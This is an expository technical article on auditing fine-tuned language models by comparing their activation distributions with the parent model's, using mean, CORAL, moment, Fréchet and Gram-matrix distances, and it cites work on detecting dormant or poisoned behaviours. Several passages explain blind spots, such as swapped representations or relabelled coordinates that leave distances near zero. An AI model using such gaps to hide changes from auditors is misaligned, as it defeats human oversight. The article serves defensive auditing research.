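# Auditing Fine-Tuned Models by Comparing Activation Distributions: Gram Matrices, Moment Matching and Maximum Mean Discrepancy

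## What is compared: two models, the same inputs and their activations

Comparing activation distributions is a way to audit a fine-tuned neural network, which is a trained network that someone has trained further for their own purpose. An auditor runs the fine-tuned model and the model it came from on the same fixed set of inputs, records their activations (the numbers each model computes on the way to its answers), and measures how much the two sets of activations differ. This is useful because a model's answers may not reveal what further training did to it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, point out that users of language models cannot observe the training pipelines behind them, and that a behaviour can lie dormant on ordinary inputs and appear only under narrow conditions.

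### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Modern language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Both compute an increment and add it, as in the formula that *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives for layer $\ell$:

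$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all layers so far. Each layer takes its input from the stream through one linear map and adds its output through another. After the last layer, a final linear map turns the vector into a score for each possible next token.

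An activation is the vector $h_\ell$ at one layer and one token. Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, has 26 layers, and each activation has 1,152 numbers. A text of 100 tokens therefore yields 2,600 activations, or about three million numbers.

Fine-tuning continues the training of such a model on a smaller and more specific data set, often pairs of prompts and desired answers. Every weight starts at its value in the parent model, and the optimiser changes it in small steps. The parent usually serves as the reference model against which an auditor compares the fine-tuned one.

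### One matrix per model and layer

For each layer $\ell$, the auditor has two matrices, $X_{\text{ref}}$ and $X_{\text{ft}}$, each with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. A column is one coordinate of the residual stream, also called a feature. A row is either one input or one token, depending on the auditor's choice. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, keep only the last token of each text, so 2,048 texts give 2,048 rows. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, stack every token of every input, so $N$ inputs of $L$ tokens give $N \times L$ rows.

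Stacking tokens produces many rows of data with little compute. But tokens from the same text resemble each other, so 10,000 tokens from fifty texts carry less information about the model than 10,000 tokens from 10,000 texts. Long texts also weigh more than short ones because they contribute more tokens.

### With and without pairing

If both models ran on the same inputs, row $i$ of one matrix belongs with row $i$ of the other, and the auditor can subtract. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) defines the paired difference at layer $\ell$ and token $j$ as

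$$\delta_{\ell,j} = h^{\text{ft}}_{\ell,j} - h^{\text{base}}_{\ell,j}$$

and averages it over 10,000 texts, separately for each of the first five tokens, at the middle layer of 33 fine-tuned models. The texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, yet the averages carried legible hints of its subject.

A comparison of activation distributions ignores which rows of the two matrices came from the same prompt. It treats the matrices as two clouds of points and checks whether the clouds have the same position, spread and shape. For position alone, ignoring the pairing loses no information, because the average of the paired differences equals the difference of the averages. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures drift without this pairing, as the distance $\lVert \mu_{\text{ft}} - \mu_{\text{base}} \rVert_2$ between the mean activations of the tuned and the base model on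 a data set.

Comparing distributions ignores which input produced which activation, and this can hide changes that leave the mean the same. For example, a coordinate might be $+1$ on text A and $-1$ on text B in the reference model, and the reverse in the fine-tuned one. Each paired difference has size 2, but the two sets of activations are identical, so every distance between the distributions is zero. Such a comparison could therefore miss a fine-tuned model that swapped its parent's representations of harmful requests with those of an equal number of harmless ones.

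Running the models on separate samples of text also makes the comparison less precise. Suppose a coordinate has standard deviation $\sigma$ in both models, and the two models' values on the same text have correlation $\rho$. The estimated shift of the mean has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)/n$ if both models run on the same $n$ texts, and $2\sigma^2/n$ if each runs on a separate sample of $n$ texts. At $\rho = 0.98$, separate samples must be fifty times as large to give the same precision.

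Sometimes the two models' activations cannot be paired by input. The reference model's activations may survive from an earlier run on texts that are no longer available. Two organisations may each hold one of the models and confidential texts that they cannot share. And when the models write their own answers, the fortieth token of one answer has no counterpart in the other, even if the prompt was the same. In all of these cases, a distance can come from the texts as well as from the models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which concerns a method for translating activations into words, separates these two sources by design. One experiment combines activations of different inputs within one model, and others combine activations of the same input across two models. An unpaired audit on different texts mixes the two sources, and only a careful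 choice of texts limits the effect of the texts on the result.

### Why the columns line up

Once the rows are no longer paired, the comparison depends entirely on the columns matching across the two matrices. If column 17 represents something different in each matrix, the difference between the two column averages is meaningless.

Nothing in the architecture gives column 17 a fixed meaning. One can rotate the residual stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get a model with different coordinates that computes the same function. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, did this to a 200-million-parameter transformer with a slightly modified normalisation step, and the loss changed by far less than it does between two random seeds. In practice, coordinates are not quite interchangeable, because some carry values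 up to twenty times larger than any other and can dominate a sum of squares. The same paper tentatively attributes these large values to Adam, an optimiser that rescales updates weight by weight. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, showed that one can also reorder a network's hidden units without changing its function, and used such reorderings to align independently trained networks before merging them.

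A fine-tuned model avoids this problem because it starts with its parent's coordinates, and small updates are unlikely to reorder them. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, tested this on several families of small language models. He matched the coordinates of two models one-to-one by how strongly their values correlated, whether positively or negatively, and counted how many matched the same coordinate in the other model. Between models with the same base, 96.2% to 100% did. One distilled model matched its parent, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on every coordinate, a sibling of that parent on 91.5%, and Qwen2-1.5B, which was pretrained separately, on 0.2%.

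Comparing Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B coordinate by coordinate fails. Using one model's activations as predictions of the other's gives an $R^2$ of −0.971, where guessing the average would give 0. Sweeney's best reordering of the coordinates, with sign flips, only raises it to −0.722, while a general linear map, which may mix all coordinates, reaches 0.467. The two models therefore share information, but in different coordinates. Son and colleagues found much the same in two vision transformers of equal width trained on different image collections. The models arranged the inputs similarly, but the cosine similarity of their raw activations was extremely low until a fitted rotation aligned the axes.

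Sweeney is the sole author of this work, and the largest models in his naturally trained pairs have about 1.5 billion parameters. Still, nothing obvious in the mechanism suggests that larger models would behave differently. The matching procedure takes little compute and needs only a modest number of shared inputs, so an auditor can run it first as a check. The check is useful because a model's supplier could relabel its coordinates without changing its behaviour, and an auditor who assumed that the columns still corresponded would then report an enormous drift where there was none.

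Unrelated models have no shared activation coordinates (columns), so researchers compare how each model relates the inputs (rows) to one another. For each text, Wolfram and Schein find the ten other texts with the most similar activations in each model, then count how many of the ten the two models have in common. In one example, layer 10 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B had seven in common. This measure requires both models to read the same texts. Distances between activation distributions don't, but they do require shared coordinates, so they suit comparisons between a model and its own descendants.

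### Loss, score and test

These distances were in use long before anyone audited language models with them. In image style transfer, a program adjusts a picture until the Gram matrices of its activations in an image classifier match those of a painting. These matrices record how features occur together. In domain adaptation, engineers train a classifier to work on a new kind of data, such as photographs instead of drawings, and penalise differences between the activations that the two kinds produce. The penalty may compare means or covariances, or it may be the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance built from a similarity function. Statisticians developed MMD for two-sample tests, which check whether two samples give evidence of different distributions.

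Style transfer and domain adaptation usually pass two sets of inputs through one network, so the activations they compare share the same coordinates. An audit compares two networks, ideally on the same inputs, and relies on their common lineage to make the coordinates correspond.

They also use the number differently, and the same formula can serve as a loss, a score or a test statistic. An optimiser reduces the loss, whose absolute size hardly matters, and a small final value shows mainly that the optimisation worked. A score is reported after training and has to be compared with something. A test statistic needs a threshold with a known rate of false alarms, and setting that threshold requires assumptions about how the data arose.

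Haselhorst and colleagues use nearly the same expression in the first two ways. They fine-tune a trusted model to imitate a suspect one by minimising, over some ten thousand harmless prompts,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{\ell}\bigl\lVert h_\ell^{\text{trusted}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\bigr\rVert_2^2 .$$

Then they freeze both models and compute the unsquared distance on new prompts, one prompt at a time. A large value flags a prompt on which the imitation failed. They express each distance in standard deviations from the average on a separate harmless group. This is a paired measure, but the same steps would apply to a distance between distributions. The steps don't make either measure a statistical test, because you can't tell from the standardised score how often a harmless model would exceed a given value.

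A test's p-value can depend heavily on its assumptions, as a calculation by Wolfram and Schein shows. They tested whether layers at matching depths in two models are more similar than other pairs of layers. A standard t-test, which treats all layer pairs as independent, gave a largest p-value of $8 \times 10^{-7}$ across all pairs of models. A resampling method that accounts for the dependence between neighbouring layers gave $4.84 \times 10^{-3}$, about six thousand times larger. The conclusion still held, but with a less extreme result it might not have. An auditor who counts every token as an independent observation makes the same mistake of ignoring dependence.

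### Almost every fine-tune moves the activations

Suppose the inputs, coordinates and threshold are all in order. The auditor then faces a more basic difficulty, which is that harmless fine-tuning changes activations too. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained four separate copies of the instruction-following version of Gemma 3 1B on four ordinary tasks and compared each with the original, token by token. He also passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, here one of 262,144 features. At layer 22 of 26 he found these average cosine similarities, where 1 means the same direction:

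| Training task | Training examples | Activations | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 50 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Fifty examples were enough to change the activations measurably. Chopra calls the raw vectors nearly identical in direction, which is a fair description of their cosine similarity but understates the distance between them. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.960 are 16 degrees apart, and the difference between them is 28% as long as either vector. Because the same change can look small in one measure and large in another, a figure for drift means little without the measure used to compute it.

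An auditor therefore wants to know how much the activations moved, where, and with what effect on behaviour. Testing whether the two distributions are identical is a poor way to find out. They almost never are, and a large enough sample will reveal the difference, so a useful test needs a stated tolerance.

How much the activations change depends on the training method as well as the task. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports an average cosine distance of about 11% for held-out entities under standard fine-tuning, and near 5% under self-distillation, which keeps a model close to its own earlier outputs. The entities also changed neighbours, so their activations had not all shifted by the same amount in the same direction.

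Differences between the models usually appear in the late layers, but this depends on the inputs. When Wolfram and Schein compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, ordinary web text produced similar activations in both models at all depths, so an auditor using only web text would have missed most of the change. Prompts written to test instruction-following produced much less similar activations in the later layers.

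The effect of drift on behaviour is the hardest to establish, because testing it requires an intervention. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) found the largest divergence between a model and its fine-tuned version at the third-to-last layer. Copying the fine-tuned model's activations at that layer into the original raised the similarity of their outputs from 0.72 to 0.79, whereas patching an early layer made a negligible difference. The drift at the third-to-last layer evidently affected the outputs, but it accounted for only part of the change in behaviour.

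The size of the activation difference alone is not enough to distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones. *Watch the Weights* (2025) tested the length of the paired difference at the middle layer as a detector, but it could not separate the different behaviours that fine-tuning had introduced. In models whose safety training included poisoned data, the safety training and the poisoning both produced large differences.

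## Comparing means, variances and covariances

The simplest distances between activation distributions compare their moments, which are averages of products of coordinates. From the $n$ rows $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of each activation matrix, an auditor estimates the first two:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} x_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i} (x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^\top$$

The mean $\mu$ gives the center of the cloud of points, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes its spread. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the variance of each feature. An off-diagonal entry is positive if two features tend to rise together, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. $\Sigma$ doesn't depend on where the cloud lies, because $\mu$ is subtracted from each point first. Gram matrices omit this step.

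### Means and variances

The mean distance, $\lVert \mu_{\text{ft}} - \mu_{\text{ref}} \rVert_2$, grows when fine-tuning shifts the activations of many inputs in a common direction. It is zero if the shifts cancel, for example when half the inputs move by a vector $v$ and the other half by $-v$. Shifts in only a few inputs also have little effect on it. If 1% of inputs move by 10 units in the same direction, the mean moves by 0.1. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* computes the distance separately for each benchmark, which prevents opposite shifts on two benchmarks from cancelling, though shifts within a benchmark still can.

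One can add the spread of each feature at almost no cost. Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer*, used this loss for style transfer, with two pictures in place of the two models:

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\Bigl[(\mu_{\text{ft},i}-\mu_{\text{ref},i})^2+(\sigma_{\text{ft},i}-\sigma_{\text{ref},i})^2\Bigr]$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of feature $i$. The loss uses only $2d$ numbers per model and layer, or 2,304 for Gemma 3 1B. It changes when a feature becomes more or less variable, but it treats each feature separately, so correlations between features can change without affecting it.

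### CORAL

Detecting that change requires the off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, compare whole matrices (the name is short for correlation alignment):

$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\,\lVert \Sigma_{\text{ft}}-\Sigma_{\text{ref}} \rVert_F^2$$

The squared Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all entries. Sun and Saenko used the loss for domain adaptation between image sources, for example from product photographs to webcam images. Average accuracy across six such transfers was 72.1% with the loss and 70.1% without adaptation. In the one transfer they plotted, training without the loss left the two sources at least 100 times further apart in this measure than training with it.

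The CORAL loss does not depend on the mean activation. If fine-tuning added the same vector to every activation, the loss would be zero, however long the vector. An auditor therefore has to report the distance between the means alongside the CORAL loss.

### Central moment discrepancy

Means and covariances say nothing about whether a distribution is lopsided or has heavy tails. Zellinger, Lughofer and colleagues (2017), in *Central Moment Discrepancy (CMD) for Domain-Invariant Representation Learning*, add higher moments, up to a chosen order $K$:

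$$\text{CMD}_K = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{ft}}-\mu_{\text{ref}} \rVert_2}{b-a} + \sum_{k=2}^{K}\frac{\lVert c_k^{\text{ft}}-c_k^{\text{ref}} \rVert_2}{(b-a)^k}$$

The vector $c_k$ contains the average of $(x_i-\mu_i)^k$ for each feature. Order 2 gives the variances, order 3 measures lopsidedness and order 4 measures the weight of the tails. Every activation must lie between $a$ and $b$. *Knowledge-Infused Prompting* (2023) stops at $K=5$ when it applies CMD to sentence embeddings. Zellinger and colleagues prove that the largest possible contribution of each order shrinks as the order rises, so omitting the higher orders loses little.

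The full definition of CMD also includes products of different features, and CMD is then zero only if the two distributions are identical. But a layer with 1,152 features has about 17 trillion such moments of order 5 alone, so people compute only the moments of single features. This version misses changed correlations, just as comparing means and standard deviations does.

### The Fréchet distance

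The Fréchet distance combines position and covariance in one number. It replaces each cloud with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance and measures how far apart the two Gaussians are:

$$\text{FD} = \lVert \mu_{\text{ft}}-\mu_{\text{ref}} \rVert_2^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\Bigl(\Sigma_{\text{ref}}+\Sigma_{\text{ft}}-2\bigl(\Sigma_{\text{ref}}^{1/2}\,\Sigma_{\text{ft}}\,\Sigma_{\text{ref}}^{1/2}\bigr)^{1/2}\Bigr)$$

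This squared distance is the smallest average squared distance that points must travel to turn the first Gaussian into the second. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced it for judging image generators, under the name Fréchet Inception Distance. They ran real and generated images through the Inception classifier and, for practical reasons, compared only the first two moments of the activations. The distance rose steadily as they added more noise, blur or black rectangles to the images.

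Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, split the distance into contributions from perpendicular directions. For images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, one direction accounted for 24.0% of the distance and the next two for 3.8% and 2.5%, in a space of 2,048 features. The mean had shifted along the first direction, towards pictures with a single clean subject. The means coincided along the second, but the generated images had only 0.56 times the variance of the real ones. An auditor could apply the same algebra to a fine-tuned model and its reference to see whether a large distance comes from one shift or from many small changes.

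Lee and Kim also give evidence that a larger distance does not always mean damage. When the generator took more steps per image, a separate quality score improved while the Fréchet distance increased, and two thirds of that increase lay along that leading direction.

### A worked example

Suppose that a layer has two features, both with mean zero in both models. In the reference model they are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and fine-tuning raises their correlation to 0.5:

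$$\Sigma_{\text{ref}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_{\text{ft}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The mean distance is 0. For CORAL, two entries differ by 0.5, so the squared differences sum to 0.5, and dividing by $4 \times 2^2 = 16$ gives 0.031. For the Fréchet distance, it helps to rotate the axes by 45 degrees. Along one diagonal the variance rises from 1 to 1.5, and along the other it falls from 1 to 0.5. The squared distance adds up the squared changes in standard deviation:

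$$(\sqrt{1.5}-1)^2+(\sqrt{0.5}-1)^2 \approx 0.051+0.086 \approx 0.136$$

The table adds three other changes to the same reference model, whose activations are Gaussian. For CMD, it shows only whether the value is zero, because its size depends on the interval chosen.

| Change | Mean distance | Means and deviations | CORAL | CMD ($K \geq 4$) | Squared Fréchet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation rises to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.031 | zero | 0.136 |
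| One mean shifts by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | above zero | 0.25 |
| Every activation doubles | 0 | 1 | 1.125 | above zero | 2 |
| Features take only the values +1 and −1, at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | above zero | 0 |

In the last row, the means, variances and correlations all match the reference, but no activations remain near the centre of the cloud. Only CMD detects the change, because it includes the fourth moment, which before clipping is 1 rather than the Gaussian's 3.

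### Fewer inputs than features

These values are for an auditor who knows the true moments. In practice the auditor has to estimate the moments from a sample, and a covariance matrix has many entries. Sun and Saenko applied their loss to 31 features, whose covariance matrix has 496 distinct entries, in batches of 128 images. A Gemma 3 1B layer has 1,152 features, so its covariance matrix has 664,128 distinct entries.

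The covariance estimate is systematically wrong when there are fewer inputs than features. A covariance matrix from 200 texts, with one activation each, has rank at most 199. It therefore has zero variance along at least 953 directions, even if the activations vary along all of them.

Sampling error can greatly inflate both distances. Suppose two models have the same activation distribution, with 1,152 independent Gaussian features of variance 1, and the auditor runs each on a different set of 200 texts. The true distance is zero, but the squared Fréchet distance between the samples will average more than 1,300. By comparison, doubling every activation in one model's layer would produce a true squared distance of only 1,152. The CORAL loss between the samples will average about 0.0025, roughly 27,000 times what a correlation of 0.5 between a single pair of features would add.

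Running both models on the same texts removes much of this error, as it does for means, and identical models then score exactly zero. An auditor who cannot do that needs more texts, or an estimator that corrects for the error. *Moment-Based Domain Adaptation* (2020) notes that the usual CMD estimate converges to the true value as the sample grows, and that squaring the norms allows an unbiased estimate, which is right on average but can still be far off for any single sample.

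The other remedies simplify the matrix, and each gives something up:

- Keeping only the diagonal leaves 1,152 variances to estimate and discards every correlation.
- Projecting both models' activations onto the 50 or 100 directions in which the reference varies most makes the matrix small, but discards any change in the remaining directions.
- Shrinkage replaces $\Sigma$ with $(1-\lambda)\Sigma+\lambda s I$, where $s$ is the average variance. This gives every direction some variance, but multiplies every difference between correlated pairs by $1-\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, CORAL would report a quarter of the change in the worked example.

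### A few very large coordinates

A few very large coordinates can dominate a sum of squares, and using more texts does not fix this. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes these coordinates as hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, concentrated at a single token position and nearly constant across inputs. The paper also cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model that another team trained without them by replacing the Adam optimiser.

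Very large activation values usually occur at the first token. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that the first token's activation vector has such a large norm in the middle layers that the activation matrix for the whole text is close to rank one. The effect disappeared in LLaMA3 8B when they removed the feed-forward contribution that creates the large values.

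A single very large coordinate can dominate CORAL's sum of squared covariance differences. Suppose each text has 100 tokens and all the tokens are stacked as rows. One coordinate is 1,000 at the first token of each text and near zero elsewhere, so its variance is about 9,900. All the other coordinates have variance 1. If fine-tuning raises the large value by 1%, that coordinate's variance grows by about 199, and the square of this change adds almost 40,000 to the sum. If fine-tuning instead doubled the variance of all 1,151 other coordinates, those changes would add a total of 1,151.

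The large value affects CMD differently. The interval from $a$ to $b$ has to include it, so the width is at least 1,000, and the formula divides differences in variance by at least a million. For ordinary coordinates, CMD therefore compares practically only the means. Clipping the activations avoids this, but hides any change beyond the clipping point.

The easiest remedy is to leave out the first token, but that discards something the model uses. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) shows that setting the four largest activations to zero in a small GPT model cut its accuracy from 63.5% to 26.0%, while zeroing four random ones had almost no effect. The paper also cites an earlier finding that replacing massive activations with their average over inputs does almost no harm. The model apparently depends on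 the large values but not on their variation. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) is consistent with this, finding that in Qwen3-4B the activation at the affected token keeps nearly the same length and direction whatever the input. A sensible compromise is to compare the means of these few coordinates separately and compute the covariance distance on the rest.

Standardisation keeps every coordinate but subtracts its mean and divides by its standard deviation, so that all coordinates have the same scale. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, recommended it after finding that one to five coordinates dominated similarity measures in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In the next-to-last layer of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed over 99% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens. The coordinates that dominated similarity were not the ones that mattered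 most to the models' predictions. This seems to conflict with the result of Fahradyan and colleagues, but Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed coordinates only in the last four layers, where fewer later computations depend on them.

In an audit, both models' activations need to be standardised with the *reference* model's means and standard deviations. If each model used its own, every mean would become 0 and every variance 1, and only differences in correlation and shape would remain. Even with the reference's values, standardisation discards the relative size of the coordinates. A coordinate that barely varied in the reference is divided by a tiny number, so a trivial change in it can dominate the result.

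### Changes of scale

The distances also depend on the scale of the activations. Multiplying both models' activations by 10 multiplies the mean distance by 10, the squared Fréchet distance by 100 and the CORAL loss by 10,000, even though the relation between the models is unchanged. Activations often differ in size from layer to layer, so a larger CORAL loss in layer 20 than in layer 5 may only reflect larger activations in layer 20.

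Small values can be misleading in the same way. Sun and Saenko's loss was tiny at the start of training because the new final layer's initial weights were very small. They also point out that a network can reduce the loss to zero by mapping every input to the same point, which would make the features useless.

Dividing by a reference quantity removes the dependence on units. A natural choice is the total variance of the reference, $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_{\text{ref}})$, for the squared Fréchet distance, and $\lVert\Sigma_{\text{ref}}\rVert_F^2$ for CORAL. The result still depends on any coordinate that dominates the total. Scaling each activation to length 1 also removes differences in length between the two models. This is harmless just before the output scores are computed in the many transformers that normalise away length at that point. It loses useful information in earlier layers,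 where the length of the residual stream vector determines how much the next layer's update can change its direction.

### Watching the silent directions

Projecting onto the directions in which the reference activations vary most discards the directions in which they vary little. *Zero-Direction Probing* (Pandey, 2025) proposes monitoring the discarded directions. If the reference activations have no component along a direction, any component that appears there after fine-tuning must be new.

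The method starts from the reference matrix $X_{\text{ref}}$ and finds all directions $v$ with $X_{\text{ref}}v=0$. If the rows are centred first, these are the directions of zero variance. They form the columns of a matrix $V_0$. The auditor then projects the fine-tuned activations onto them and divides by the total:

$$\text{SNL} = \frac{\lVert X_{\text{ft}}V_0 \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_{\text{ft}} \rVert_F^2}$$

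Pandey calls this spectral null-leakage. Suppose a reference has two features whose values are always equal, so the silent direction is $(1, -1)$. A fine-tuned activation of $(1, 0.8)$ would then leak $0.2^2/2 = 0.02$ of its total squared length of 1.64, or 1.2%.

The paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how well the score works on a real model. It may work poorly in practice. Real activations rarely have exactly zero variance in any direction, so the auditor must choose a cut-off below which variance counts as zero. Also, when there are fewer rows than features, many directions appear to have zero variance only because the sample is small, and new texts would produce leakage even in the reference model.

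Pandey's alarm threshold is also very lenient. His formula treats the fine-tuned activations as Gaussian noise, equally strong in all directions, whereas an unchanged model on the same inputs would score zero. With 1,152 features, 100 silent directions, 10,000 rows and $\alpha = 0.05$, the alarm sounds only when leakage exceeds 8.7% of the total squared length. Massive activations make the test even less sensitive. If the first of every 100 tokens has an activation 1,000 times as long as the others, the other 99 make up only 0.01% of the total, so they could move entirely into silent directions without setting off the alarm.

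Pandey also overstates one theorem, which concludes that any leakage makes the smallest eigenvalue of $\Delta^\top\Delta$ positive, where $\Delta$ is the matrix of paired differences. A change along a single silent direction is leakage, but it leaves the eigenvalue at zero in every other direction, so the smallest eigenvalue is still zero. His bounds imply only that the largest eigenvalue is positive.

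Even a well-calibrated version would miss changes among directions in which the reference already varies. In the worked example, the reference varies in every direction, so there is no silent direction to monitor, and the method would miss the rise in correlation to 0.5.

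## Comparing Gram matrices

A Gram matrix is computed without subtracting the mean, so it depends on both the mean and the covariance of the activations. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, used Gram matrices to render a photograph in the style of a given painting, and most later uses derive from theirs.

### Content loss and style loss

Their program passes images through VGG-19, a classifier whose convolutional layers apply the same $N$ filters at each of $M$ positions in the image. A layer's activations form a table $F$ with one row per filter and one column per position. The program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step until they match the photograph in content and the painting in style.

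The content loss compares the new image with the photograph position by position:

$$L_{\text{content}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}\bigl(F_{ij}-P_{ij}\bigr)^2$$

Here $P$ holds the photograph's activations at the same layer. The loss rises if a roof moves to the other side of the picture. If we replace the two images with two models and the positions with tokens, the loss is a sum of squared differences between paired activations, which Haselhorst and colleagues also minimise.

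The style loss first reduces each image to its Gram matrix and then compares the matrices:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_{k} F_{ik}F_{jk}, \qquad L_{\text{style}} = \frac{1}{4N^2M^2}\sum_{i,j}\bigl(G_{ij}-A_{ij}\bigr)^2$$

$A$ is the Gram matrix of the painting. An entry $G_{ij}$ is large if filters $i$ and $j$ respond strongly at the same positions. Each entry is a sum over all positions, so shuffling the positions leaves the matrix unchanged. Li and colleagues explain that each position counts as a separate sample, so a layer of 14 by 14 positions gives 196 samples.

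Gatys and colleagues also generated images from the style loss alone. These had the painting's colours and local structures but lost its overall arrangement. For the mixed images they took the content loss from one layer and the style loss from five, and weighted style 1,000 or 10,000 times as heavily as content. They acknowledge that style and content cannot be fully separated, because usually no image exactly matches both the content of one image and the style of another.

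Discarding position is a limitation even for textures. Jing, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Style Transfer*, note that Gram matrices do poorly on regular patterns with long-range symmetry. They describe a remedy by Berger and Memisevic, who also correlate features a fixed number of pixels apart. An auditor of a language model could similarly correlate activations at neighbouring tokens, which would make the comparison sensitive to some changes in token order.

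### Mean and covariance in one matrix

Risser, Wilmot and Barnes (2017), in *Stable and Controllable Neural Texture Synthesis and Style Transfer Using Histogram Losses*, relate the Gram matrix to the moments. Write each activation as the mean $\mu$ plus a deviation from it, and multiply out. The cross terms average to zero, which leaves

$$\frac{1}{n}G = \Sigma + \mu\mu^\top$$

where $n$ is the number of samples and $\Sigma$ is the covariance, here divided by $n$ and not $n-1$. The CORAL loss even has the same factor in front, $1/4d^2$, once the sample count moves inside the square. It is in effect the style loss with the means removed.

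The Gram matrix is the sum of the covariance and the outer product of the mean with itself, so a change in the mean can offset a change in the covariance. Risser and colleagues give the example of a feature that equals 0.707 everywhere and another that is 0 at half the positions and 1 at the rest. Both have a mean square of 0.5, so their Gram matrices are equal, although their means are 0.707 and 0.5 and their standard deviations are 0 and 0.5. They argue that this ambiguity makes brightness and contrast drift across large synthesised textures.

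Correlations between many features don't rule such cases out. Risser and colleagues searched numerically for transformations that change the variances but keep the Gram matrix, with 1 to 16, 32 and 64 features, and found one every time. They fix this by adding a loss that matches the full histogram of each feature. Fine-tuning is unlikely to produce an exact cancellation by accident, but a partial one would make the drift look smaller than it is.

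The Gram distance also depends on how far the mean activation lies from the origin. For example, suppose two uncorrelated features have variance 1, and the second keeps a mean of zero. If fine-tuning raises the first mean from 0 to 0.5, the style loss is 0.004. If it raises that mean from 10 to 10.5, the loss is 6.6, about 1,700 times as large for the same shift. In a language model, the few massive coordinates would therefore dominate a Gram distance just as they dominate CORAL, and they need the same separate treatment.

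### Tokens in place of image positions

For a language model, the rows of the activation matrix $X$ are tokens and the Gram matrix is $X^\top X$. A transformer applies the same weights at every token, as a convolutional layer does at every position, so an important part of the analogy holds. But the analogy also relies on assumptions that hold less well for text.

Positions in a texture can reasonably be treated as interchangeable samples because a texture looks much the same all over, but tokens differ more by position. Each token's activations depend on everything before it, so the last token of a prompt reflects far more text than the second, and the first often has a massive activation. A sum over tokens averages over these differences. It also grows with the number of tokens, so an auditor has to divide by the token count before comparing samples of different sizes.

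Another difference is that Li and colleagues match layers of VGG-19 in which negative values have been set to zero, whereas residual stream coordinates can be positive or negative. The algebra also does not imply that a text's Gram matrix captures its writing style.

An auditor must also decide whether to compute one Gram matrix per text or a single matrix over all tokens. One per text is the equivalent of style transfer, which computes one per image, but it requires running both models on the same texts. A single matrix removes that requirement, but opposite changes in different texts can then cancel, as they can in the mean distance.

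### Opposite signs, same matrix

Suppose the reference model's activations on two inputs are $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, and the fine-tuned model's are $(-2,-1)$ and $(-1,-2)$. Every entry of the Gram matrix is a sum of products of two coordinates, and reversing both factors leaves a product unchanged:

$$X_{\text{ref}}^\top X_{\text{ref}} = X_{\text{ft}}^\top X_{\text{ft}} = \begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix}$$

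The Gram distance is zero. Yet the means are $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(-1.5,-1.5)$, which lie 4.24 apart.

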